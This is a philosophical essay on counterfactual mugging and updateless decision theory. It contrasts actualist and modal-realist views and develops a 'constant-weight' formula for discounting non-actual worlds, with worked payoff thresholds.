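Two modal realists can thus agree on every detail of every world and still disagree about the rescue. One cares about all children equally and counts the news of a drowning in another world against saving Righty, so she is indifferent between saving Righty and not. The other cares about what she brings about, or about the people who share her world, so she gets into the boat to save Righty.

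## A lost coin toss and a prize in the other world

Roz could do nothing for the child in the other world, but in counterfactual mugging an agent's decision seems to affect what happens in another world, because a predictor there gives or withholds a prize according to what the agent would do in this one. The case comes from *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post on the online forum LessWrong.

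Suppose a predictor called Omega visits Ruth. Omega is completely honest, and it can work out what she would do even in situations she never faces. It tells her that it tossed a fair coin and is asking her for $100 because the coin landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over the $100 after tails. Nothing else depends on her answer. She will never meet Omega again, and she knew nothing about the deal until the coin had landed.

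| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth would pay after tails | she gains $10,000 | she loses $100 |
| Ruth would refuse after tails | $0 | $0 |

### Before and after the toss

The prior gives each side of the coin probability one half, so the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth $0. But once Ruth updates on tails, heads has probability zero, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0.

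Under the prior, paying is better by a wide margin. It would still be the better policy with a biased coin if the probability of heads were above 1/101. Omega's predictions don't need to be perfect either. Let a be the probability that it predicts payment from someone who would pay, and b the probability that it predicts payment from someone who would refuse. With a fair coin, paying is better if 0.5 × $10,000 × (a − b) is more than 0.5 × $100, or a − b is more than 0.01. If Omega is equally reliable about both sorts of people, it only has to be right more than 50.5% of the time.

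If Ruth had known about the deal in advance, she would have wanted to bind herself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses Omega. He rules this out by having Omega appear only after the toss. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if she would sometimes commit in advance to a different choice from the one she would make at the time. Causal and evidential decision theorists are both inconsistent in this way, though they disagree about when it is too late to commit. If Ruth can commit before Omega examines her, her commitment will cause its prediction, so both theorists tell her to commit. If Omega has already examined her but she doesn't yet know how the coin landed, a causal theorist tells her not to commit, because committing can no longer bring her the prize. An evidential theorist still tells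 her to commit, because doing so is evidence that Omega predicted payment. Once she knows that the coin landed tails, both tell her to refuse.

In Newcomb's problem, the evidential theorist gives up $1,000 because taking only the closed box is good news about what it contains. Ruth's choice can't give her such news, because she already knows that she won't get the $10,000. So the dispute about her case is mainly about whether she should update on that knowledge.

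The same structure can arise without a superhuman predictor. In a card game from *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice draws a card that is either High or Low and may show it. Suppose that the two are equally likely, and that another player who knows her habits then estimates the probability that the card is High. Alice loses $100 times the square of that estimate. When she has a Low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, the other player can infer that a hidden card is High, so she loses $100 whenever she draws a High card, or $50 on average. If she never shows her card, the estimate stays at one half and she loses only $25 each time. To follow this better policy, Alice must give up $25 when she has a Low card for the sake of what would have happened if she had drawn a High one.

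### Choosing a policy

Later the same year, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed what became known as updateless decision theory. Dai treated the agent as a computer program, S, that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. Any larger program that runs S, or a logically equivalent program, on this input will get the same output. The physical universe can be represented as such a larger program. If the agent isn't sure which program represents its universe, it keeps a list of candidates and chooses the output with the highest expected utility over the whole list. It never assigns a candidate probability zero because of an observation, but it can ignore any candidate in which its output makes no difference.

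Wei Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program that runs once for each side of the coin. (He swapped heads and tails, but this version follows Nesov's.) S starts each run with $100. In the tails run, S decides whether to pay, and the program subtracts $100 if it does. In the heads run, Omega's prediction routine computes what S would do after tails, and the program adds $10,000 if S would pay. If S pays, it ends with $0 in one run and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, it ends with $100 in both, so paying is better by $4,950 on average.

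Omega's prediction in the heads run depends on S even though nobody there asks S for money. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains how this differs from causal decision theory. A causal theorist imagines changing the agent's physical act while everything causally separate from it, including Omega's prediction, stays the same. An updateless theorist imagines changing the output of every instance of the agent's decision algorithm.

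A simpler formal version of the theory does without programs. It has the following ingredients:

- a set of possible worlds w, each with a prior probability P(w);
- a set of situations in which the agent might have to choose, and the actions open to her in each;
- policies π, each of which assigns an action to every situation;
- an outcome function o(w, π), which gives what happens in world w if the agent's policy is π;
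- a utility function u, which gives the value of each outcome.

The agent chooses the policy with the largest prior expected utility:

EU(π) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × u(o(w, π))

In Ruth's case there are two worlds, heads and tails, each with probability one half. She has to choose only if the coin lands tails and Omega asks her for $100, so her only policies are "pay" and "refuse". If utility equals dollars, the values of u(o(w, π)) are the four entries in the table above, and the formula gives $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing. Ruth makes no choice in the heads-world, but the outcome there still depends on her policy. The worlds differ only in how the coin lands. There is no separate world for "tails, and Ruth refuses", because her policy is an input to the outcome function.

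In Wei Dai's original version of updateless decision theory, the agent chose the best output for each input separately. In his later version, she chooses a whole policy. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) states both versions formally. The difference matters when choices in different situations have to match. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees how a coin has landed and can take $10 or $20, but she gets nothing if she would have chosen differently after the other result. An agent who considers each result separately may take $10 because she expects she would have taken $10 after the other result, while an agent who chooses a whole policy takes $20 after both. Ruth has only one situation to consider, so she pays under either version.

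If Ruth updates on the coin landing tails, she won't pay even if she chooses a policy rather than an act, because with heads ruled out, the policy of paying is worth −$100, just like the act. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the general point that acting as one would ideally have precommitted requires both choosing a decision rule and not conditioning on one's observations.

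The formula also doesn't specify what Ruth values. Suppose she stops caring what happens in the heads-world once she learns the coin landed tails. Both heads entries then get the same utility, say 0. Paying is worth −$50 and refusing $0, so she refuses even though her probabilities haven't changed. To justify paying, she needs a reason to keep valuing the $10,000.

### If nobody receives the prize

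For an actualist, there is a complete and consistent story in which Ruth receives $10,000, but the story is false and nobody has the money. Nesov wanted readers to see the case in roughly this way. He asks whether giving up $100 for a benefit that is only counterfactual is "winning". According to LessWrong, he pointed out that the slogan "rationalists should win" could be taken to favour refusing. In a postscript, he asks readers to assume that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly every branch of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which different results occur in different branches of one physical reality. Readers then can't assume that another Ruth is collecting the prize in another branch.

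An actualist who pays must therefore appeal to the merits of the policy or to some earlier commitment. One commenter on Nesov's post asks the reader to imagine that the coin landed heads and Omega apologised, saying it would have given her $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that she would refuse to pay after tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the commenter argues, she should want to be that sort of person now, which means paying when Omega asks. Another commenter objects that the two results are no longer equally likely, because the coin has already landed. The deal won't be repeated, and paying doesn't raise anyone's chance of getting $10,000.

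The argument for paying assumes that if it is good to be the sort of person who does something, it is rational to do it when the time comes. *On Functional Decision Theory* rejects a similar inference in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Most people who take one box leave with $1,000,000, and most who take both leave with $1,000. But the paper considers taking both rational because it always brings $1,000 more than taking one. The same reasoning applies to Ruth, since people who would pay do better on average but refusing leaves her $100 better off.

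In two variants, the merely possible prize becomes actual money. Suppose Ruth hears of the deal before the toss and can bet $5,050 on tails at even odds. If she is going to pay Omega after tails, she ends up $4,950 ahead either way, because after heads she gets $10,000 and loses the bet, and after tails she wins the bet and pays $100. In the other variant, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if she would also have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead in the actual world, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. This gives an actualist a good reason to consider what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way. It is a weaker reason to pay in Nesov's case, where Ruth learns of the deal too late to bet and paying only loses her money in the actual world.

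*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating such verdicts as "cooperating with your past self" rather than as part of decision theory. An actualist can accept this reason, since Ruth's past self is an actual person. But Ruth's past self had never heard of Omega, so she made no commitment about it. She would have made one if offered the chance, but people don't usually think that a promise they would have made binds them.

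A commenter on Nesov's post compares the case to a lottery. While you are out, someone comes to your house selling the last two tickets, one of which will win $10,000. Your friend Bob buys one for you for $100, it loses, and Bob asks for his money back. Some readers thought you would owe it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you have a long-term relationship with Bob, and that the prize in the story doesn't depend on your willingness to repay him. For an actualist, a more important difference is that Bob really spent $100 for your benefit, while Omega has spent nothing on Ruth.

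The appeal to the prior also depends on what Ruth's prior contained. *Embedded Agency* notes that updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, and Ruth might have foreseen other predictors. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines one called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. Suppose Ruth's prior gives probability q to meeting No-mega and 1 − q to meeting Omega. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and refusing is worth $10,000 × q, so paying is better only if q is below about 0.33. An agent who updates can ignore No-mega because she has met Omega instead, but an updateless agent should pay only if she considered No-mega unlikely enough from the start.

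People's intuitions about the case also depend on its details. LessWrong reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that most people agree to pay if Omega is a regular part of the environment and often makes such offers. But if Ruth pays in repeated rounds, she can win actual prizes later, and LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* suggests that a causal theorist would pay then too, so this intuition gives little support to paying for the sake of a merely possible prize. One commenter on Nesov's post raises the stakes by having Omega ask for fifteen murders because it would have revealed something of immense value if the coin had landed heads. Another replies that anyone who seems to face this demand is more likely to have gone insane, but a third says that this avoids the question. An actualist can answer that the victims would be actual and the people who would have benefited are not, but she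 then needs to explain why the same contrast doesn't count against paying $100.

Ruth also has a reason to pay if she might be a simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction. According to LessWrong, causal and evidential theorists can then agree with the updateless theorist. Suppose that before every toss Omega simulates asking Ruth for money after tails, and the simulated Ruth can't tell that she isn't the real one. She might then be a simulation before heads, a simulation before tails, or the real Ruth after tails. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses two ways of dividing probability among such positions in Newcomb's problem. "Halfing" gives heads and tails one half each, so in Ruth's case paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $4,975. "Thirding" gives each of the three positions one third, so paying is worth $3,300.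 Both calculations assume that the simulated Ruth cares about the real Ruth's money. This version differs slightly from the case Nesov described, because the $10,000 may be an actual payoff and Omega has told the simulated Ruth something false about the coin.

### If somebody receives the prize

A modal realist believes that some women very like Ruth do have $10,000 from Omega, but this does not give Ruth a stronger reason to pay. Nesov and Wei Dai do not discuss Lewis's modal realism in their posts.

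In some of Lewis's worlds, the coin lands heads. Some of Ruth's counterparts there win the prize because they would have paid after tails, and others get nothing because they would have refused. In other worlds, the coin lands tails, and some counterparts pay while others refuse. All of these worlds exist whatever Ruth does, so her choice doesn't change how many counterparts win or how much they receive. A modal realist who cares equally about money in every world should therefore be indifferent, as the pure utilitarian was about rescuing Righty. One who cares only about her own world should keep the $100.

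Ruth's disposition does affect what would have happened to *her*. On Lewis's theory, "If the coin had landed heads, Ruth would have won $10,000" is true if her counterparts win in the heads-worlds nearest to her own. Those worlds match hers up to the toss, so her counterparts there have the disposition she had before it. If she was disposed to pay, Omega predicts this and they receive the prize, but if she was disposed to refuse, they get nothing. Heads-worlds with winners still exist in that case, and the winners are just as rich, but they resemble Ruth less closely. Her disposition affects only which heads-worlds are nearest, not how much money anybody has. She may still care which are nearest if she wants it to be true that she would have won.

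Her choice after the toss may not affect even that. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, explains that if the laws are deterministic, standard theories of counterfactuals must deny either that the laws would have held if someone had chosen differently, or that the initial conditions would have been the same. Lewis's ranking of worlds allows a small breach of our laws to keep the past the same. Suppose Ruth refuses. On Lewis's ranking, if she had paid, a small breach would have occurred shortly before her choice, so she would still have been disposed to refuse before the toss, and the nearest heads-worlds would still have contained no prize. By contrast, on a theory that keeps the laws and lets the past vary, her paying might have required a different past, in which she was disposed to pay and Omega predicted it. She could then say that if she had paid,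 she would have won the prize had the coin landed heads. But she still could not say that her paying would have added a winner to the collection of worlds.

### Two meanings of "all possible worlds"

Someone might tell Ruth to pay because paying is best across "all possible worlds", but that phrase is ambiguous. It can mean everything that could be, including worlds where Ruth pays and worlds where she refuses. It can also mean every result that chance might have produced while her policy stays the same. The formal version of updateless decision theory uses the second meaning.

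To compare the two, suppose that the four combinations of heads or tails with paying or refusing count equally. The average over all the possibilities is then ($10,000 − $100 + $0 + $0)/4 = $2,475, and Ruth's choice can't change it. The equal weights are only an illustration, because Lewis has infinitely many worlds and offers no obvious way to average over them.

| What "all possible worlds" means | Average if Ruth pays | Average if Ruth refuses |
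|---|---|---|
| Everything that could be | $2,475 | $2,475 |
| Heads and tails, with her policy held fixed | $4,950 | $0 |

The prize depends on Ruth's choice only if the worlds are states of chance and her policy is the same in all of them. An actualist can use these worlds because they are entries in a calculation, and nobody needs to live in them. A modal realist can use them too, but she believes that all the combinations exist, so she needs a reason to ignore half of them. She might say that she cares only about people who decide as she does. This is an egocentric concern in Lewis's sense, and his theory of what exists doesn't require anyone to have it.

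If the toss depended on a quantum event and the many-worlds interpretation were true, both results could occur in branches that share Ruth's past. Her policy would be the same after heads as after tails, except in rare branches where some other quantum event changed her decision. A woman in the heads-branches would then really receive $10,000 if Ruth was disposed to pay, and nothing if she was not. Someone who cared about both sets of branches would have a straightforward reason to adopt a policy of paying. Unlike Lewis's worlds, these branches don't include every possibility, so they can contain more or fewer winners. In the postscript, Nesov removes this reason to pay by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the branches.

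Wei Dai seems to combine the two meanings. He suggests that a general decision theory should by default assume what the physicist Max Tegmark calls the Level IV multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists physically. An agent there tries to "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. Even if everything possible already exists, the agent still has something to optimise if we treat it as the program S. Other programs refuse Omega, but S gives the same output wherever it runs on the same input. If S pays, its owner gets the prize wherever Omega correctly predicts S and the coin lands heads. S can ignore the programs whose decisions don't depend on its own, which amounts to holding its policy fixed. Lewis's counterparts of Ruth, by contrast, only have to resemble her, so they can decide differently.

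But what S returns on a given input is a mathematical fact. If S pays, then "S refuses" is a contradiction, and it isn't true in any structure. S can still consider refusing, because it doesn't yet know what it will return. To compare its options, it must estimate what would follow from each output, including one that will turn out to be impossible. Wei Dai leaves this as an open problem and assumes for now that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" that can supply the estimates.

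## The same coin toss when other worlds count for less

Suppose Omega would have given Ruth $101 after heads instead of $10,000, and the rest of its offer is the same. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100, or 50 cents. An updateless agent therefore still pays the $100 after tails, and an agent who updates still refuses. But someone who thinks the heads-world matters, though less than her own, might pay when the prize is $10,000 and refuse when it is $101. The constant-weight view makes sense of that combination.

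### Who has come close to the view

No published work seems to state the constant-weight view exactly, though several authors have stated parts of it. Wei Dai came closest in 2014, when he asked whether there is anything between updating fully and not updating at all. He suggested that an agent might care less about worlds in which she doesn't exist as a conscious observer, without being completely indifferent to them. In his example of the $101 prize, a fully updateless agent would pay, but an agent who cared less about the other world, or about the version of herself in it, would not.

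Wei Dai didn't say how much less other worlds count. He also discounted worlds according to whether the agent is an observer in them, rather than whether they are actual. The difference matters when an agent's choice affects what she can observe.

On Bricker's account, someone who discounts other worlds can point to a real metaphysical difference in status between them and ours. But he gives merely possible people the same sorts of qualities as actual ones, so a merely possible toothache would hurt as much as an actual one. The difference in status doesn't explain why the merely possible toothache should matter less, let alone why it should matter half as much rather than a tenth as much.

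Ethics has a similar partial discount. Sorensen, in *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth*, argues that what a person would have done in other circumstances affects how much praise or blame she deserves, but less than what she actually does. The analogy with Ruth's prize is loose, because what a person would have done can reveal a character she actually has, while the $10,000 that Omega never paid does not.

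### A formula for the view

Since neither Bricker nor Wei Dai gives a formula, the one below is a reconstruction, and the figures in the rest of the discussion follow from it and not from any published treatment. An agent who knows which world is actual values a policy π by

V(π) = (1 − λ) × u(o(@, π)) + λ × EU(π)

Here @ is the actual world, u(o(@, π)) is the utility of what happens there if the agent has policy π, and EU(π) is the policy's prior expected utility. The other-world weight λ ranges from 0, where the agent cares only about the actual world, to 1, where she is fully updateless. If she isn't sure which world is actual, she replaces u(o(@, π)) with its average under her updated probabilities.

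EU(π) also includes the actual world, so that world enters the formula twice. With a fair coin and λ = 0.1, Ruth's tails-world gets a weight of 0.9 from the first term and 0.05 from the second, or 0.95 in all, and the heads-world gets the remaining 0.05. Every non-actual world keeps the same fraction λ of its weight under the prior.

Bricker describes two ways of combining many worlds with absolute actuality, and each suggests a different picture of this double entry. On what he calls the creation version, actual things are separate from the whole realm of possible ones, and our world has an exact duplicate among the merely possible worlds. Our world would then count in the first term and its duplicate in the second. On the transformation version, the actual world is itself one of the possible worlds, with the extra property of being actual, so its two entries add up and the arithmetic is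 the same as on the creation version.

### How large the prize has to be

Let c be what Omega asks for, G the prize, and q the prior probability of the world where Omega would pay it. If Ruth pays after tails, she loses c in the actual world, and her policy has a prior expected utility of qG − (1 − q)c, which equals q(G + c) − c. Putting these into the formula gives

V(pay) = −(1 − λ)c + λ[q(G + c) − c] = λq(G + c) − c

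Refusing is worth 0, so Ruth should pay if

λ > c / [q(G + c)]

For a fair coin and a payment of $100, the threshold falls quickly as the prize grows.

| Prize after heads | Value of the paying policy on the prior | Smallest λ at which Ruth pays |
|---|---|---|
| $101 | $0.50 | just over 99.5% |
| $200 | $50 | just over 66.7% |
| $1,000 | $450 | just over 18.2% |
| $1,900 | $900 | just over 10% |
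| $10,000 | $4,950 | just over 2% |

So Wei Dai's conclusion about the $101 prize is right for any discount of more than about half a percent, but an agent with a smaller discount would still pay. If the prize is $10,000, Ruth needs to give the heads-world only about a fiftieth of the concern an updateless agent gives it in order to pay.

Reluctance to pay for a $101 prize is not strong evidence that people discount other worlds, because the policy is worth so little on the prior that a slight doubt about Omega is enough to make refusing better. If Omega is equally reliable about people who would pay and people who would refuse, it must be right more than 99.5% of the time for even a fully updateless agent to want to pay. A $1,000 prize is a better test, because an updateless agent should then pay as long as Omega is right more than 55% of the time, while an agent with λ = 0.1 should refuse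 even if Omega is never wrong.

The card game in *Embedded Agency* is a more everyday example. Alice does better on average if she hides her Low cards, because if she hid only High cards, hiding a card would reveal that it was High. If the most she can lose counts as 1, hiding a Low card loses her 1/4 and saves her 3/4 in the world where she draws a High one. With c = 1/4, G = 3/4 and q = 1/2, the threshold is (1/4)/(1/2 × 1) = 1/2. If Alice gives other worlds less than half their prior weight, she shows the card as soon as she sees that it is Low. An agent with λ = 0.1 will therefore pay Omega for a large enough prize but won't hide a Low card in this game, unless she expects to play again and wants a reputation for hiding her cards.

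However small λ is, it doesn't limit what Ruth might sacrifice unless it is zero. With a fair coin and λ = 0.1, she should pay whenever the prize is more than 19 times the cost. By the same calculation, if utility is proportional to lives, an agent with λ = 0.1 in the commenter's case should commit the fifteen murders Omega demands if Omega would have saved more than 285 people after heads. Anyone who finds that demand outrageous however many people Omega would have saved needs either a rule against killing or λ = 0, since no other value of λ rules it out.

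### Binding herself before the toss

Before the toss Ruth has observed nothing that favours either side of the coin, so her updated probabilities are just her prior. Both terms of the formula then contain the same expected utility:

(1 − λ) × EU(π) + λ × EU(π) = EU(π)

Before the toss, Ruth doesn't know which world to discount as non-actual, so she should choose exactly as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would, whatever the value of λ. With a fair coin, she should want to bind herself to pay whenever the prize is larger than the payment. But if λ is 0.1 and the payment is $100, once the coin has landed tails she wants to refuse unless the prize is more than $1,900. For every prize between $100 and $1,900, she would bind herself beforehand and wish afterwards that she hadn't.

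If the prize is $1,000, being bound to pay is worth $450 to Ruth before the toss, so she would give up to that amount for a contract that held her to it. After tails, paying is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $1,100 − $100 = −$45. She would now give up to about $47 to be released, since a fee paid in the tails-world has a weight of 0.95. Someone who sold her first the contract and then the release could collect from her twice. If Omega foresaw the release, it wouldn't give her the prize after heads, and the contract would have gained her nothing.

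The same thing happens at every λ below 1, over a range of prizes that narrows as λ rises. For a $100 payment and a fair coin, the range runs from $100 to $300 at λ = 0.5 and from $100 to about $122 at λ = 0.9. At λ = 0 it has no upper end. A positive λ therefore limits the damage, while an agent who updates fully has no such limit. With λ = 0.1, for example, Ruth never refuses a $100 payment that belongs to a policy worth more than $900 on the prior, whatever the probability of the prize.

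A defender of the constant-weight view can deny that Ruth has made any mistake. A father might vote for a lottery as the fairest way to assign school places and then, when his daughter loses, wish very much that she had a place. He still thinks the lottery is fair, but now he knows which child is unlucky. Similarly, Ruth's λ stays the same while she learns which of the two worlds has the greater claim on her. This explains why her preference shifts, but other people can still exploit the shift, which Ruth can foresee.

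Ruth could avoid the problem by committing in advance. *Embedded Agency* describes updateless choice as doing "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recommends committing now, once and for all, to whatever it would have been good to be committed to. It compares this to the philosopher Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, on which an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do. If Ruth keeps such a commitment, she will act from then on as if λ were 1. The constant-weight view would still be true of what she cares about, but it would no longer guide what she does. The view itself supports making the commitment, because before any given toss, committing is the better choice at every value of λ.

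### Why the weight can't be the same for every world

"One fixed weight" could also mean that each non-actual world counts for the same amount, say a twentieth as much as the actual one, regardless of its prior probability. Ruth's decision would then depend on how finely she divides up the possibilities, even though this reading looks simpler.

Suppose the prize is $1,000 and Ruth distinguishes only two worlds, heads and tails. Paying costs her $100 in the actual world, and the prize in the heads-world counts for only a twentieth of its value, or $50, so she should refuse. Now suppose she also distinguishes ten breakfasts she might have eaten, none of which has anything to do with Omega. This gives ten heads-worlds, with prizes that count for $50 each, and nine non-actual tails-worlds, with payments that count for $5 each. Paying is worth −$100 + $500 − $45 = $355, so she should pay.

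Under the λ formula, breakfast makes no difference. If she divides the heads-world into ten equally likely versions, each has a prior probability of 1/20 instead of 1/2, and their total weight is unchanged.

There is also no finest division to appeal to if the number of worlds is infinite. Infinitely many heads-worlds, each with a fixed positive weight, would contribute an infinite gain, infinitely many tails-worlds an infinite loss, and the sum would be undefined. Wei Dai runs into a related difficulty in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. If all possible worlds are real and probability is an agent's degree of belief about which one she is in, then before she has observed anything she seems to have no reason to favour one world over another. But the weights can't all be equal, because they have to add up to 1, and over an infinite list of worlds equal weights add up to infinity if they are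 positive and to zero if they are zero.

The constant-weight view therefore needs a prior, and uses it in two ways. Before the toss, the one half that Ruth assigns to heads measures how likely she thinks the heads-world is to be actual. After tails she knows it isn't, so the one half in the formula now measures how much that world's payoffs matter compared with those of other non-actual worlds. Someone who thinks the unlucky deserve more concern might want to weight the worlds differently, but the view as stated rules this out without giving a reason. If Ruth did change the weights, they would no longer cancel before the toss, and she might want to turn down bets that every ordinary decision theory recommends.

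### The drowning child again

Roz's problem was that if every possibility is real, the total over all the worlds is the same whether she rescues Righty or not. Let T be that fixed total, averaged over the worlds with whatever weights Roz uses, and let a saved child count as 1 and a drowned child as 0. In the formula, rescuing Righty is worth (1 − λ) × 1 + λT, and staying ashore is worth (1 − λ) × 0 + λT. Rescuing her is better by 1 − λ, which is positive for any λ below 1, so any extra concern for the actual world, however slight, gives Roz a reason to get into the boat.

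At λ = 0.99 this reason is worth only a hundredth of a life, but that doesn't make it easier for Roz to justify sparing her shoes instead of saving the child. If the total is fixed, it already includes every spoiled pair of shoes in every world, so her own shoes also count only at 1 − λ, and the comparison between shoes and child is unchanged. Roz will therefore behave exactly like someone who cares only about the actual world. This solves her problem, but it also means that her concern for the other worlds never affects what she does.

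Applied to the toss, the assumption means that the collection of worlds contains the same winners and losers whatever Ruth does. Paying is then worth −(1 − λ) × $100 + λT and refusing is worth λT, so she should refuse at every λ below 1, however large the prize. Deriving the thresholds for paying required the restricted set of worlds from the formal version of updateless decision theory, in which only the coin varies and the agent has the same policy in every world.

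| | Every possibility exists, so the total is fixed | Only chance varies, and the agent's policy is the same in every world |
|---|---|---|
| Roz | rescues the child if λ is below 1, is indifferent if λ = 1 | rescues the child at any λ |
| Ruth | refuses if λ is below 1, is indifferent if λ = 1 | pays if λ is above the threshold |

This is awkward for someone who accepts the constant-weight view because she believes that the other worlds exist. Bricker, for example, requires everything possible to be true in some world, which puts Ruth in the first column. Such a realist can still use the second column, by caring only about people who decide as she does. But then her belief that the worlds exist makes no difference to her choices, because an actualist who regarded the heads-world as a false story, and counted its payoffs at a tenth of their face value, would use the same formula and make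 the same choices.

### Indifference to worlds without an observer

Wei Dai made his suggestion in reply to Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, who was trying to work out what updating amounts to for an agent that chooses whole policies. On one interpretation, which Fallenstein called pseudo-Bayesian decision theory, the agent never rules out the worlds that her evidence seems to exclude. She stops caring what happens in them. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

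the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × m(w, π) × u(o(w, π))

where m(w, π) is 1 if she exists in w as an observer in the situation where she has to decide, and 0 if she doesn't. Every outcome in a world without such an observer thus gets a utility of 0.

In Ruth's case this agrees with ordinary updating. She faces Omega's request only in the tails-world, so she gives the prize no weight and refuses. Updating would raise the probability of tails from one half to 1, which would double the value of each policy without changing their ranking. The two approaches agree whenever the agent's policy doesn't affect whether she will be there to make the choice. A comment on *EDT with updating double counts* likewise treats excluding worlds where one doesn't exist as a kind of updating that makes no difference in normal situations.

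Giving every outcome in other worlds the same utility is different from giving those worlds a constant weight. A pseudo-Bayesian Ruth doesn't mind whether Omega would have paid her $101, $10,000 or nothing, since each counts as 0. If she instead gives other worlds a weight of λ = 0.1, the differences between these outcomes shrink but remain, and a big enough prize can still outweigh her loss.

Fallenstein found that the pseudo-Bayesian rule goes wrong when an agent's choice determines whether she gets to make it. In a milder version of the example, Omega wakes a woman from suspension in 2100 and may give her a button that would leave her slightly worse off if she pressed it. Humanity has either flourished or died out, and she can't change which. Omega gives her the button if humanity flourished and it predicted that she would press, or if humanity died out and it predicted that she wouldn't.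 Otherwise it wakes her without one.

Suppose a flourishing humanity is worth 1,000,000, extinction 0, and pressing the button −1. The two fates were equally likely, and Omega is right 99% of the time. An updateless agent doesn't press, because a policy of pressing doesn't change humanity's chances and loses her 1 in half of all cases. A pseudo-Bayesian agent counts only the worlds where she holds the button. Humanity flourished in most of these worlds if her policy is to press, and died out in most of them if her policy is not to press. By her count, the policy of pressing is worth about 495,000 and the policy of not pressing is worth 5,000, so she presses, although this saves nobody.

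The agent still presses unless she gives almost full weight to the worlds where she doesn't hold the button. If she gives them a weight of λ instead of 0, which is the most literal way to apply Wei Dai's suggestion, pressing is better by 490,000 × (1 − λ) − 0.5. At λ = 0.999, the margin is still nearly 490. A discount of little more than one part in a million is enough to make her press.

The constant-weight view can avoid this result, because a world's being actual doesn't depend on whether the agent holds a button in it. But the formula needs an added rule that the agent should hold fixed everything her act doesn't cause, including what she sees and whether humanity survived, when she calculates the actual-world term. Pressing then reduces value by 1 in the actual world and by an average of 0.5 on the prior, with no gain in either, so she should not press the button at any λ.

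Fallenstein also objected that the pseudo-Bayesian rule is sensitive to adding the same number to every utility, even though an ordinary utility function represents the same preferences after such a change. For example, suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that she will press some button. A pseudo-Bayesian agent presses if the world that contains her has a utility above 0, so adding a constant can reverse her choice. The rule thus brings in the utility of not existing, which plays no part in ordinary updating. Under the λ formula, adding a constant raises the value of every policy by that constant, so the best policy stays the same.

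The instruction to hold fixed what one sees also shows what a small discount can prevent. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses a case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb that will burn her to death. Omega put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right-hand box on seeing the bomb. If it had predicted that she would take the left-hand box, it would have put nothing in that box. Omega's predictions are wrong one time in a trillion trillion.

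Functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, recommends the left-hand box. On the prior, people with that policy almost always find it empty and have nothing to clean up. If cleaning up counts as a loss of 1 and burning to death as a loss of 1,000,000, the left-hand policy has an expected loss of only a trillionth of a millionth on the prior, against about 1 for the right-hand policy. But in the actual world the bomb is there, and taking it means a loss of 1,000,000. An agent with λ = 0.999 multiplies that loss by 0.001, gets 1,000, and takes the glitter. She would choose to burn only if her λ were above 0.999999. Yet at λ = 0.999 she would still pay Omega $100 even when the prize was $101. So a person can agree with updateless theorists about almost every offer of money and still refuse to die for an advantage that she can see she doesn't have. Before Omega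 made its prediction, she would have agreed to be bound to the left-hand box, but after seeing the bomb she would be very glad that she wasn't.

### Whether an updateless agent can be selfish

Wei Dai considered an intermediate position mainly because he doubted that a fully updateless agent could be selfish. Most people care more about themselves than about others. If somebody made an exact copy of Ruth, each woman would want good things for herself in particular. But a fully updateless agent fixes her values before she observes anything, including which copy she is, so both copies would rank every outcome the same way and neither would favour herself.

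In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends only on its own perceptions, as with AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximise the rewards it receives.
- Its utility depends on the state of the world and never changes, and from the beginning it includes a detailed description of the individual that the agent is to favour.
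- Its utility depends on the state of the world but changes with experience. The agent begins by caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

An agent that values only its own perceptions refuses to pay Omega after tails, and so does an agent that stops caring about people whose observations differ from its own. Before the toss, both would have wanted to be agents that pay. An agent whose values include a permanent description of the individual it favours avoids this conflict, but people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. Wei Dai suspects that humans have one of the two unstable designs, or once had one and have since settled into fixed values.

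A commenter replied that an agent doesn't need a description of itself, because it can point to itself. A number stored in a computer's memory can refer to a place in a file, and it keeps referring to the right data as long as it stays on that computer. The comparison explains well how selfishness could arise in an agent that wasn't born with a description of itself. But if someone copies the number to a computer with different files, it refers to something else. Copying a person has a similar effect, because each of the two Ruths then points to herself and their aims diverge.

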